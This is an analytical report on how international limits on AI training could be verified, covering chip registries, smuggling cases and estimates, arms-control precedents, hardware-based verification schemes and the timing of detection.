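Memory and packaging look like better places to watch than logic factories, since almost everything that passes through them ends up in an AI chip. Logic factories also supply phones and personal computers, so an order for AI chips is harder to spot among their other orders.

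TSMC made nearly three million pieces of AI chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own products. They went to Huawei, although American rules had barred such sales to the company since 2020. Researchers found out in October 2024, when they examined a Huawei processor, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China for the US Congress and argues for tighter controls. The case shows the main weakness of a chokepoint, which is that the supplier can know who placed an order without knowing who will use the chips. TSMC's single mistake about the user put more computing power out of sight than any smuggler is known to have moved.

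### Following a chip from the factory

Tracking would begin with production records. If a packaging plant reports the serial number of every finished chip, monitors can check the total against the memory and silicon it used. A sales registry then records each buyer and each resale. Scher and Thiergart would start this way, with factory monitoring or a declared and inspected inventory, and then keep monitoring the chips.

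Monitors also need to know where the chips are. Inspectors can visit, count them and leave cameras. Once chips are secure enough, a cheaper method is for each chip to answer messages from servers at known places and sign its replies with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place. Existing chips would need an additional processor or ordinary inspections.

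Inspectors can check a site's declared chips by testing a random sample. If 5% of the chips are missing, testing 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, inspectors need to test about 300. These sample sizes are nearly the same for a site with a million chips as for one with 10,000.

The last step is to account for any discrepancies. Journalists at Bloomberg did this for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 could be in China, in storage or in a data centre that nobody had listed. A tracking system needs a rule for these gaps, such as a deadline for explaining them and a halt to further sales if the buyer misses it.

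Small errors in a chip registry would matter because the total is so large. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 1% of that would fill two clusters of 100,000. A registry that started now would also have to find the chips already sold, though these would be a shrinking share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, chips sold before the registry opened would make up 40% of it after a year and 16% after two, but they would still amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents until they wore out.

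### What smuggling reveals about tracking today

No international registry of AI chips exists. The closest test of one is the American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022, which many buyers have evaded. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's computing capacity but roughly a third of China's.

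The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts the total for false allegations and undetected cases. This gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. The second method draws heavily on work by CNAS (2025), an American think tank that found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites. Those listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though the sellers' figures were unreliable.

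The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring about the scale of smuggling but less informative about how often monitors catch a smuggler. Nobody has measured the share of smuggled chips that come to light. Epoch AI assumed it was about 25%, with a wide range around that figure, drawing partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

If 25% is about right, a big buyer still faces poor odds. If a secret project needs ten shipments and each independently has a 25% chance of discovery, the chance that all ten go unnoticed is under 6%. This overstates the risk to a smuggler with one method that works every time, and a project that needs only a few thousand chips may get by with a single shipment. But the known cases are consistent with larger schemes being more likely to be noticed. Two of the 12 cases on Epoch AI's list, Megaspeed and a scheme at the American server maker Super Micro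 Computer, account for almost 90% of the computing power.

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that a senior executive and two associates arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the accused allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to satisfy auditors. The executive has pleaded not guilty. If the charges are accurate, auditors would have had a better chance of detecting the dummy equipment by switching the servers on than by counting boxes. The indictment came in March 2026, long after the shipments, so the case is weak evidence that smuggling can be discovered in time.

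The sellers' own staff are another weak point. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the sale of 130 advanced servers to Chinese customers and described an Nvidia manager as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

Customs records can reveal shipments that companies leave out of their own records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* describes a case involving another $300 million of servers, in which Malaysia and Singapore also appear. The American government has begun to respond with a new licence requirement for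 shipments to five countries, with an exception for businesses based in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. That exception may matter because CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

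A system for tracking chips under an agreement might work better than these controls. Reselling the banned chips is legal in China, and the Chinese government has no reason to help enforce an American ban against its own companies. If China had signed an agreement that let its companies buy declared chips, fewer of them would need smugglers. But a government that decided to cheat could bring more skill and money to smuggling than the businesses caught so far.

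Chinese companies can also get round the ban legally by renting chips abroad. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance was using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company. That is about 80,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Huawei's whole Horinger site. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. A location check would show that ByteDance's rented chips were in Malaysia, but not who was using them. Tracking therefore has to cover cloud companies' customers, or at least the few who rent thousands of chips at once.

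The sellers' records do not cover chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million. Much of Huawei's output has relied on foreign parts that it stockpiled or smuggled, and the supply of memory is now the main limit on its production. American officials thought Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, whereas Epoch AI's figure for that year is 800,000. The stockpiled parts may explain some of this fourfold difference, but such wide disagreement makes it hard to account for the chips of the largest producer outside American control.

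### Countries outside an agreement

A small coalition can be enough if its members control something that outsiders can't do without. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are home to most of the companies at the chokepoints in the chip supply chain, and Japan makes other important chipmaking equipment. Together they could deny large numbers of advanced chips to any country without its own chip industry, and could require buyers to join the coalition. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips in this way reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. They also suggest that the United States could control frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while, if export controls and very strong security around trained models preserved its lead.

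China is the obvious exception. If it stayed outside an agreement and lost all access to foreign memory, its factories could still supply enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's best chips, each worth roughly half an H100, by Epoch AI's estimates. Together, those chips would equal about 120,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in under a month, although Huawei's less mature software would probably slow them down.

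Whether a non-member could undo the agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. If members only want to stay ahead of China, they have little to fear, since Huawei's entire output for 2026 amounts to about 60% of one American site, Colossus 2. If they want nobody to train a model above a fixed size because such a model would be dangerous in anyone's hands, any non-member that can reach that size defeats the purpose, however far behind it is. The second kind of agreement needs China as a member but, so far, few others.

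The formula can include a non-member. If b is the chance that it does the forbidden work, the chance that somebody does becomes

1 − (1 − b)(1 − a(1 − q))^n

Suppose each of five members has a 5% chance of cheating, inspectors catch cheating 90% of the time, and the one non-member has a 30% chance of running a programme. The chance that at least one programme goes ahead uncaught is then about 32%. Perfect inspection of the members would only reduce it to 30%. Money spent on lowering the non-member's 30%, by controlling chips or persuading it to join, would do far more good than extra inspections.

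Countries with no frontier developers can also raise b by hosting data centres for outsiders, as Malaysia does legally for ByteDance. These countries are easier to bring into an agreement because they depend on imported chips. A non-member that publishes its models is harder to deal with because it gives people in every member country what their own developers have agreed to withhold. Given the lags measured in 2026, restraint by the leading developers might delay that access by only four to seven months.

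The lag might lengthen if the leaders stopped, because followers learn partly by copying them. The House committee cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese developers had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models to extract their abilities. With no stronger model to copy, those developers would have to do more of the research themselves, though nobody knows how much that would slow them down.

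## Permitted work that looks like forbidden work

Even if every chip were registered, monitors would know where the chips were but not what they were being used for. A company with 100,000 declared chips might be using them to answer customers' questions, simulate the weather or train a forbidden model. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the work itself, which a government may refuse for reasons unrelated to cheating.

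### Why dual use blocks some agreements and not others

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone can't explain why states have limited missiles but not drones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) therefore splits dual use into two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

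When permitted and forbidden work look alike (low distinguishability), violations are hard to detect, so monitors need more access. That access is dangerous if the technology has many other uses (high integration), because inspectors will see more than they came to check. Someone who visits a shipyard to count battleships may learn about every other vessel built there. States can cope with either problem alone, because they can inspect a technology that has few other uses and watch an easily recognised one from outside. If a technology has both problems, they need inspections that they can't safely allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

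| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | Is it in wide use? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos, from about 1970 | Yes | No | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Plants that make nuclear material | No | No | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections |
| Warships between the world wars | Yes | Yes | Limits that spies could check |
| Fermenters and other biotechnology since 1953 | No | Yes | A ban without inspections |
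| AI clusters | No | Yes | No limits so far |

Permitted work can become easier to distinguish from forbidden work as a technology develops. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in isolated silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the first limits followed in 1972.

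By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of them twice because they had changed. Five ended up in the dead zone, and of those only biotechnology produced a notable agreement. The pattern is clear, but Vaynman and Volpe did the classifying themselves, and most of the categories contain few cases. Their account of the missile talks also differs from the one Vaynman wrote with Coe, in which they credit better satellites for the success of 1972. The two explanations are compatible, because an analyst's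 chance of telling a silo from a launch pad depends on both the quality of the satellite images and how distinctive the silo looks.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter, a tank in which microbes grow, can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. It is hard to tell which from the outside, and an inspector who looked inside might discover a valuable industrial process unrelated to weapons. This helps to explain why the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. That gap let the Soviet Union run a huge secret weapons programme behind civilian institutes.

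There were political causes too. States spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. The confidentiality dispute was largely another form of the integration problem, since biotechnology had so many uses that companies feared for their secrets. Biodefence made military and peaceful work harder to tell apart, because the convention allows research on defences against the same diseases that an attacker might use. The dispute over export controls was also about trade.

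The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is good evidence that technology didn't determine which treaties got inspectors. Chemical plants also serve both permitted and forbidden purposes, and chemicals are used throughout the economy, yet the treaty has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe explain that chemical weapons had only a small military role, so inspections mainly threatened trade secrets, and industry pressed for rules to protect them. But they also describe biological weapons as a specialised military tool, so integration can't fully explain why only the chemical treaty got inspectors. Much of the difference is therefore left to political explanations.

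### Enough access to deter, but not enough to harm

Coe and Vaynman turn this conflict between detection and secrecy into a condition for a deal. Inspections raise τ, the chance of detecting secret arming, but they can also raise what the watching state would gain from a conflict. There is therefore a floor, τ_min, below which monitoring is too weak to deter cheating, and a ceiling, τ_max, above which the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If outside intelligence can't reach the floor, a deal is possible if and only if

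τ_min ≤ τ_max

In other words, some level of access must be high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe. The floor comes from the same inequality as for a deal without inspectors, with the higher chance of detection and with punishments that reflect what the inspectors have learned. The ceiling is the largest τ that satisfies

1 + δA(τ) + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A(τ) is the value of a conflict to the watching state once it has that much access. As before, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, W is the value of conflict to the other state once it is armed, V is what that state gets if the deal collapses before it is armed, k is the cost of arming and δ discounts the future. The right side is the total the two states have to share, at one unit per period forever. The left side is the current period's unit plus what each state could get by walking out.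 The watching state would attack while its information is fresh, and the inspected state would expel the inspectors and arm. If the left side is larger, no division of the total can keep both states in the deal.

The simpler condition for hiding, B > K + qL, also sets a floor on the chance of detection needed to deter it. In the earlier example, with a gain B of 100, a concealment cost K of 20 and a loss L of 200, the floor was 40%. Suppose satellites and informants provide 25%, so inspections have to provide the rest. If the inspected government thinks any access that raises the chance above 35% would expose its air defences, there is no deal, even though both sides would be better off with one. Inspections that reveal fewer secrets could raise this ceiling to 40%. A heavier penalty could instead lower the floor. If L rose to 320, the 25% from satellites and informants would be enough, and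 the states could do without inspections.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because monitors could demand as much access as they needed. The result depends on full access being certain to expose cheating quickly, which is a strong assumption when a forbidden computation runs on the same chips as permitted ones. But it explains why proposals for AI focus so much on separating proof of compliance from secrets.

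### The evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three rivalries that together account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In Iraq, the Special Security Office both hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who interviewed its staff or searched his palaces would also have learned how to reach him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so Iraq had reason to fear this. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed was to a site of this kind, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger.

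Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It worried that if inspectors found out, France would stop relying on Britain's promise of help against Germany. France would not accept limits on these forces without inspections. Army recruits and aircraft factories were also hard to classify as military or civilian, because a government could call up civilians and switch a commercial factory to making bombers.

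The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the most useful test, because the same two countries first failed to agree and then succeeded. Satellites could not reliably follow these small missiles on mobile launchers, so both sides needed inspections. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for continuous access to only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Inspectors also used radiation detectors to distinguish missile types by their neutron emissions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

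Equipment had improved, and the Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. It argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest can make arms control possible.

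The private British and Iraqi records are persuasive because leaders who only wanted an excuse to refuse inspections would not have needed to repeat it among themselves. The Soviet evidence is thinner. Coe and Vaynman also chose cases in which an arms race took place, so their study shows that the trade-off is common in such races, but not how often states overcame it before a race began.

### Where this leaves AI

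Both theories seem to count against limits on AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect the obstacles to be insurmountable for military AI, since it will resemble civilian AI and states won't let rivals study their algorithms. They suggest restricting how states use the technology instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done. NIPP, an American defence think tank, similarly objects that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy.

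These objections are strongest against a rule about military AI. A limit on all training above a certain size, whoever does it, requires inspectors to measure the amount of computing but not to judge its purpose. Chips are also much easier to count than talent. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles in the 1930s, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easy to check but would have harmed the civilian economy far too much. A limit on all large training runs would be less drastic, though it would still block useful models along with dangerous ones.

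Vaynman and Volpe's forecast also goes beyond their evidence. Their study excluded components, supporting technologies and means of production, and an AI cluster is arguably all three. They note that including such technologies would have made their results look stronger, since no agreements limit them, but that states often had little reason to want those limits. If states come to want limits on AI, the history of anti-satellite weapons is a more relevant warning.

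### What monitors would have to check

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four subgoals. Monitors must establish that:

- the declared work happened as the developer described it
- that work complied with the rule
- known data centres did no other large-scale work
- nobody had a hidden cluster or a large, scattered collection of chips

For example, a developer might violate the second subgoal by honestly declaring a model that breaks the rule, or the third by accurately describing a permitted model while secretly training a forbidden one.

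They then propose six "layers" of verification. Each is a set of methods that could, if it worked fully, cover all four subgoals:

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips sign records of what they have run | Some features exist, but are probably hackable | Secure versions may require new chips |
| Network taps | Copy samples of the data that chips exchange | Needs research and manufacture | The best versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
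| Analog sensors | Compare power use and other signals with the declared work | Needs research and manufacture | Small violations disappear in measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Could start soon | Depends on how few people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already exists | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

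Monitors would use the sensors to check whether a site's declared work accounts for its power consumption. If a site declares training that should use 60% of its computing capacity, but its power consumption implies 90%, the owner would have to explain the other 30%. To check that the declared training is real, monitors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of it on a computer they trust and compare the results. A dishonest owner could try to slow the declared work down so that it accounts for more of the power, so monitors would also need to know how fast it should run. Baker and colleagues consider several of these calculations unsolved.

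Features inside the chips would provide the most precise information, but they have to withstand tampering by an owner with a government's resources and years of physical access. Such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant features. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in silicon after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Security can improve, however. Publicly known methods of breaking into iPhones were common ten years ago, but they no longer work on phones with recent software.

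Baker and colleagues conclude that a determined state could probably defeat the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They don't put a date on that. Harack and colleagues do, in judgements about what states could verify immediately and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
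| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These are estimates by researchers who want verification to succeed, and the five years start only when states make the effort. But Harack and colleagues make demanding assumptions: that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

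Harack and colleagues agree with Vaynman and Volpe that weapons are a very hard case, but they disagree about data centres. Vaynman and Volpe assume that monitors would have to see inside a state's AI systems, whereas Harack and colleagues expect a machine to examine the systems and report only whether they comply.

### Proving compliance without revealing the work

Harack and colleagues outline a two-part scheme. Narrow-purpose hardware in each data centre would record evidence of what the centre's chips did. Because these devices would have only one job, both sides could examine them more easily than they could examine an AI chip. A separate data centre, which both sides had inspected, would then test the evidence in private.

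Baker and colleagues describe how such a testing centre might work. The inspected state sends its models, data and code to computers that the verifier provides and secures, so the verifier can trust the results. The computers run the agreed tests and output only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". The state controls the space around the computers and everything that leaves it, so it can trust that its models stay secret.

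Confidential computing aims to let a verifier test a developer's model while the test questions and the model both stay secret. Each party encrypts its data and gives access only to a program that both have checked. The chip runs that program without exposing the data and signs the result, which proves which program produced it. This protection depends on the chip's security.

A more detailed design does not rely on any one processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world. Each gateway would hash all the data passing through it, producing short fingerprints that change if the data changes. The verifier would receive only these hashes. It would later pick some at random, and the owner would have to supply the original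 data to a secure testing centre. As with random tests of chips, the sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of records. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The owner could hide messages in the timing of the traffic through the gateway or in unused parts of its address labels, so the gateway rewrites both. The verifier could try to extract secrets along with the hashes, so an optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives.

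The design has important gaps. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but it does not directly stop the work itself, and it relies on guards or cameras to rule out hidden cables. It also can't find an undeclared site. Testing the original data may be difficult too, because AI chips don't always produce exactly the same output from the same input. Cankaya and colleagues had not yet built a device, but thought a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration in a few months.

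Ideally, monitors could check a training run with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Checking the proof would also take much less computing than the run itself. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), which is about checking the outputs of AI systems, cites a result that limits how much less computing a check can take when the original computation consults an outside source of answers, even if privacy doesn't matter. The result doesn't rule out private checks of training, but it is one reason to expect monitors to depend on samples and physical safeguards as well as proofs.

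Some of the components have worked on a small scale. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy software non-profit OpenMined, using confidential computing to run safety tests on AI without exposing confidential information. Developers have also published a limited tool for certifying how a model was produced, and Daley cites a method for measuring and reducing leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. These demonstrations are useful, but the partners in the pilot wanted it to succeed, whereas an agreement between rivals needs equipment that works even when its host is trying to defeat it. In August 2026, Daley still considered it conjecture that monitoring could keep frontier developers' secrets safe from a hostile state.

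### Better analysis reveals more secrets too

Daley adds that the analysis that helps monitors detect a forbidden training run also helps them draw other conclusions from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. Even a narrow answer, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases, could help a rival predict when the next model will be ready. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data with the AI available five years later.

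This can create a feedback loop. A state that fears such conclusions gives monitors less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley therefore argues that a technically better monitor can make agreement harder.

Better analysis of information that a rival can already collect raises the chance of detection without any new access, and a state can't protect that information by refusing inspections. Satellites, for example, made the missile limits of 1972 easier to verify because they needed no one's permission. Better analysis can make states less willing to cooperate, but mainly when it is applied to data they hand over voluntarily, and the risk depends heavily on how much they share. One yes-or-no answer about a site each month conveys at most 12 bits of information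 a year. A daily yes-or-no report on each of 100,000 chips could convey 36.5 million bits a year, enough to reveal a detailed pattern of work. States can keep the detailed records inside the testing centre and release only the monthly answer.

Coe and Vaynman suggest another remedy, a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. Iraq's experience shows that this can fail if a rival's spies join the inspectors. A shared testing centre would partly automate the third party's role, with fewer people to recruit but more hardware to examine.

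Some secrets will probably stay off limits to inspectors, however good their equipment is. The 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this compromise because inspections of the bases could have helped the United States choose targets. A similar compromise would be riskier for AI. A bomb also needs nuclear material from plants that inspectors were watching, whereas an exempt military data centre could train a forbidden model from start to finish. An agreement could limit that risk by exempting only a small, fixed number of chips, but monitors would still have to confirm the number.

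Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes could block monitoring that is technically feasible, and they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Companies own most of the relevant chips, and their customers' private data passes through the cables a gateway would have to tap.

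## Finding a programme in time to act

Monitors with all the access they want can still find a violation too late. Other governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after the weapons existed. Warning time, the period between detecting a programme and its completion, has to be longer than other states need to respond. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that an American assessment of the START missile treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Satellites and inspectors help mainly with collecting information.

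Slow detection can also tempt states to cheat even when they would rather keep their promises. Baker observes that when monitoring is weak, each side has a reason to cheat first in case the other does.

### How the IAEA decides when to inspect

Nuclear inspectors have the most fully worked-out standard for timely detection. Two numbers largely determine how often they need to check for diversion, the secret removal of civilian nuclear material for a bomb. The first is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The second is the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

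The agency's estimates of conversion time are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary plants and made all the other parts of the bomb. They also leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, detection should take about as long as conversion, unless inspectors have already concluded that the state has no secret nuclear work. The agency turned this into timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon it should notice the loss of a significant quantity. A goal of one month means at least 12 checks a year:

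| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Checks a year | Chance that a check comes before conversion is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month | 12 | 23–33% |
| The same, as oxides or other pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month | 12 | 23–70% |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months | 4 | 33–100% |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year | 1 | 25–100% |

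The last column is a simple calculation for a state that takes the material at a random moment. If inspectors come every 30 days and the state needs ten days, they have a one in three chance of arriving in time. A state that knows the timetable can take the material the day after a visit and have almost a month before the next one. Inspections at short notice and at random times remove this advantage.

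Even when the agency meets its goals, the warning may come just as the state finishes, leaving no time to respond. The goals are therefore better at deterring diversion than at stopping it. In practice there would usually be more time, because few states have a complete set of secret plants ready to process the material.

Critics have attacked the quantities as well as the timetable. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the significant quantities are about eight times too large. If one kilogram of plutonium is enough for a bomb, inspectors looking for a loss of eight kilograms may not notice that one is missing. The agency has also not always kept to its timetable. The American think tank FDD (2017) reports that in 2000 the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of facilities with material that a state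 could use in a bomb without further enrichment, and partly met them at another 7%. It missed them altogether at about 20 of these 276 facilities.

More frequent checks also compete for money with more sensitive ones. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes wide disagreement about which matters more, and even about what "timely" means. The IAEA has since moved towards a plan for each state. It works out every path by which that state could obtain a significant quantity and estimates how long it would have to detect each step. By its figures, the 440 kilograms of Iranian uranium whose location it could not verify in early 2026 amount to more than ten significant quantities, with a conversion time of one to three weeks.

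### The chance of detection in time

The IAEA's timetable starts from material that inspectors have already counted. For a programme that nobody has declared, discovery is more a matter of luck. Suppose that observers find such programmes at an average rate of r per year, that the programme takes T years and that a response takes R years. Observers then have to find it within the first T − R years. The chance that they find nothing for that long is exp(−r(T − R)), so the chance of detection in time is

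q = 1 − exp(−r(T − R))

If T is no longer than R, q is zero. Suppose r is 0.5, so observers take two years on average to find a programme, and a response takes six months. The table shows the condition for hiding, B > K + qL, with the resulting values of q and the same gain (B = 100), concealment cost (K = 20) and loss (L = 200) as before.

| Length of programme | Chance of detection in time (q) | Expected cost of hiding (K + qL) | Does hiding pay? |
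|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 83% | 185 | No |
| 2 years | 53% | 126 | No |
| 18 months | 39% | 99 | Just |
| 1 year | 22% | 64 | Yes |
| 6 months | 0% | 20 | Yes |

The same observers who easily deter a four-year programme can't deter a one-year programme unless they find programmes twice as fast or states raise the penalty from 200 to about 360. A faster response would not be enough by itself, because even with an instant response q, the chance of finding the programme in time to act, would be 39%, just short of the 40% needed. If the response time R rose to a year, q would fall from 22% to zero for the one-year programme, but only from 83% to 78% for the four-year programme.

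The formula treats r and T as independent, but a government that wants to finish sooner usually needs more people and equipment at once, and these are easier to notice. Suppose the total work is fixed and r rises in proportion to the programme's size. Squeezing four years of work into one then raises r from 0.5 to 2, and q is 63%, which is still enough to deter. A large footprint therefore gives some protection against a state that hurries by spending more, but none against a state that finishes sooner because the work has become easier, as may happen with AI research.

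A constant r is also unrealistic. A data centre is easiest to recognise during construction, so observers who miss it then may not find it for a long time.

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, has made one of the few attempts to estimate these quantities for AI. Its Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The group puts the chance that such a project would stay hidden and be fast enough at under 10%.

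If the project needs ten years, observers don't have to be very good. With a response time of six months, an r of 0.24, or about one discovery every four years, gives a q of 90%. If the project needs only two years, the same r gives a q of 30%. The estimate of the programme's length is therefore crucial, and it depends on how many chips a state could hide. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity, with 80% confidence, for a Chinese effort that began a year before the deal. The group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain.

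Slowing America down would benefit China, but that benefit would come from the agreement itself, and China would put it at risk by cheating. It therefore belongs in L as well as among the reasons to sign. This weakens the objection, raised by a reader of the scenario, that China might sign and cheat anyway because slowing America down would be worth something even if the secret project failed.

### Deterrence during a pause

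Gan, an economist, uses the same formula to ask how long two rivals could keep an agreed pause in AI development. A cheat wants to overtake a rival that has stopped, so T is the time it needs to catch up. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and the race resumes. Cheating is no better than complying if

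q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires a q of only 32%. But a state that cheats anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would require monitors who find violations six times as fast. Deterring a calculating government is much easier than stopping one that has miscalculated.

Gan's values are illustrative, but the model implies more generally that a fixed standard for detection goes out of date. During the pause both countries stop improving their AI but continue to build data centres, so a secret project that starts later has more chips. A country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after one year and 5.7 months after two. A rule that guaranteed detection within ten months would therefore be adequate at first, but a year later it would detect cheating too late.

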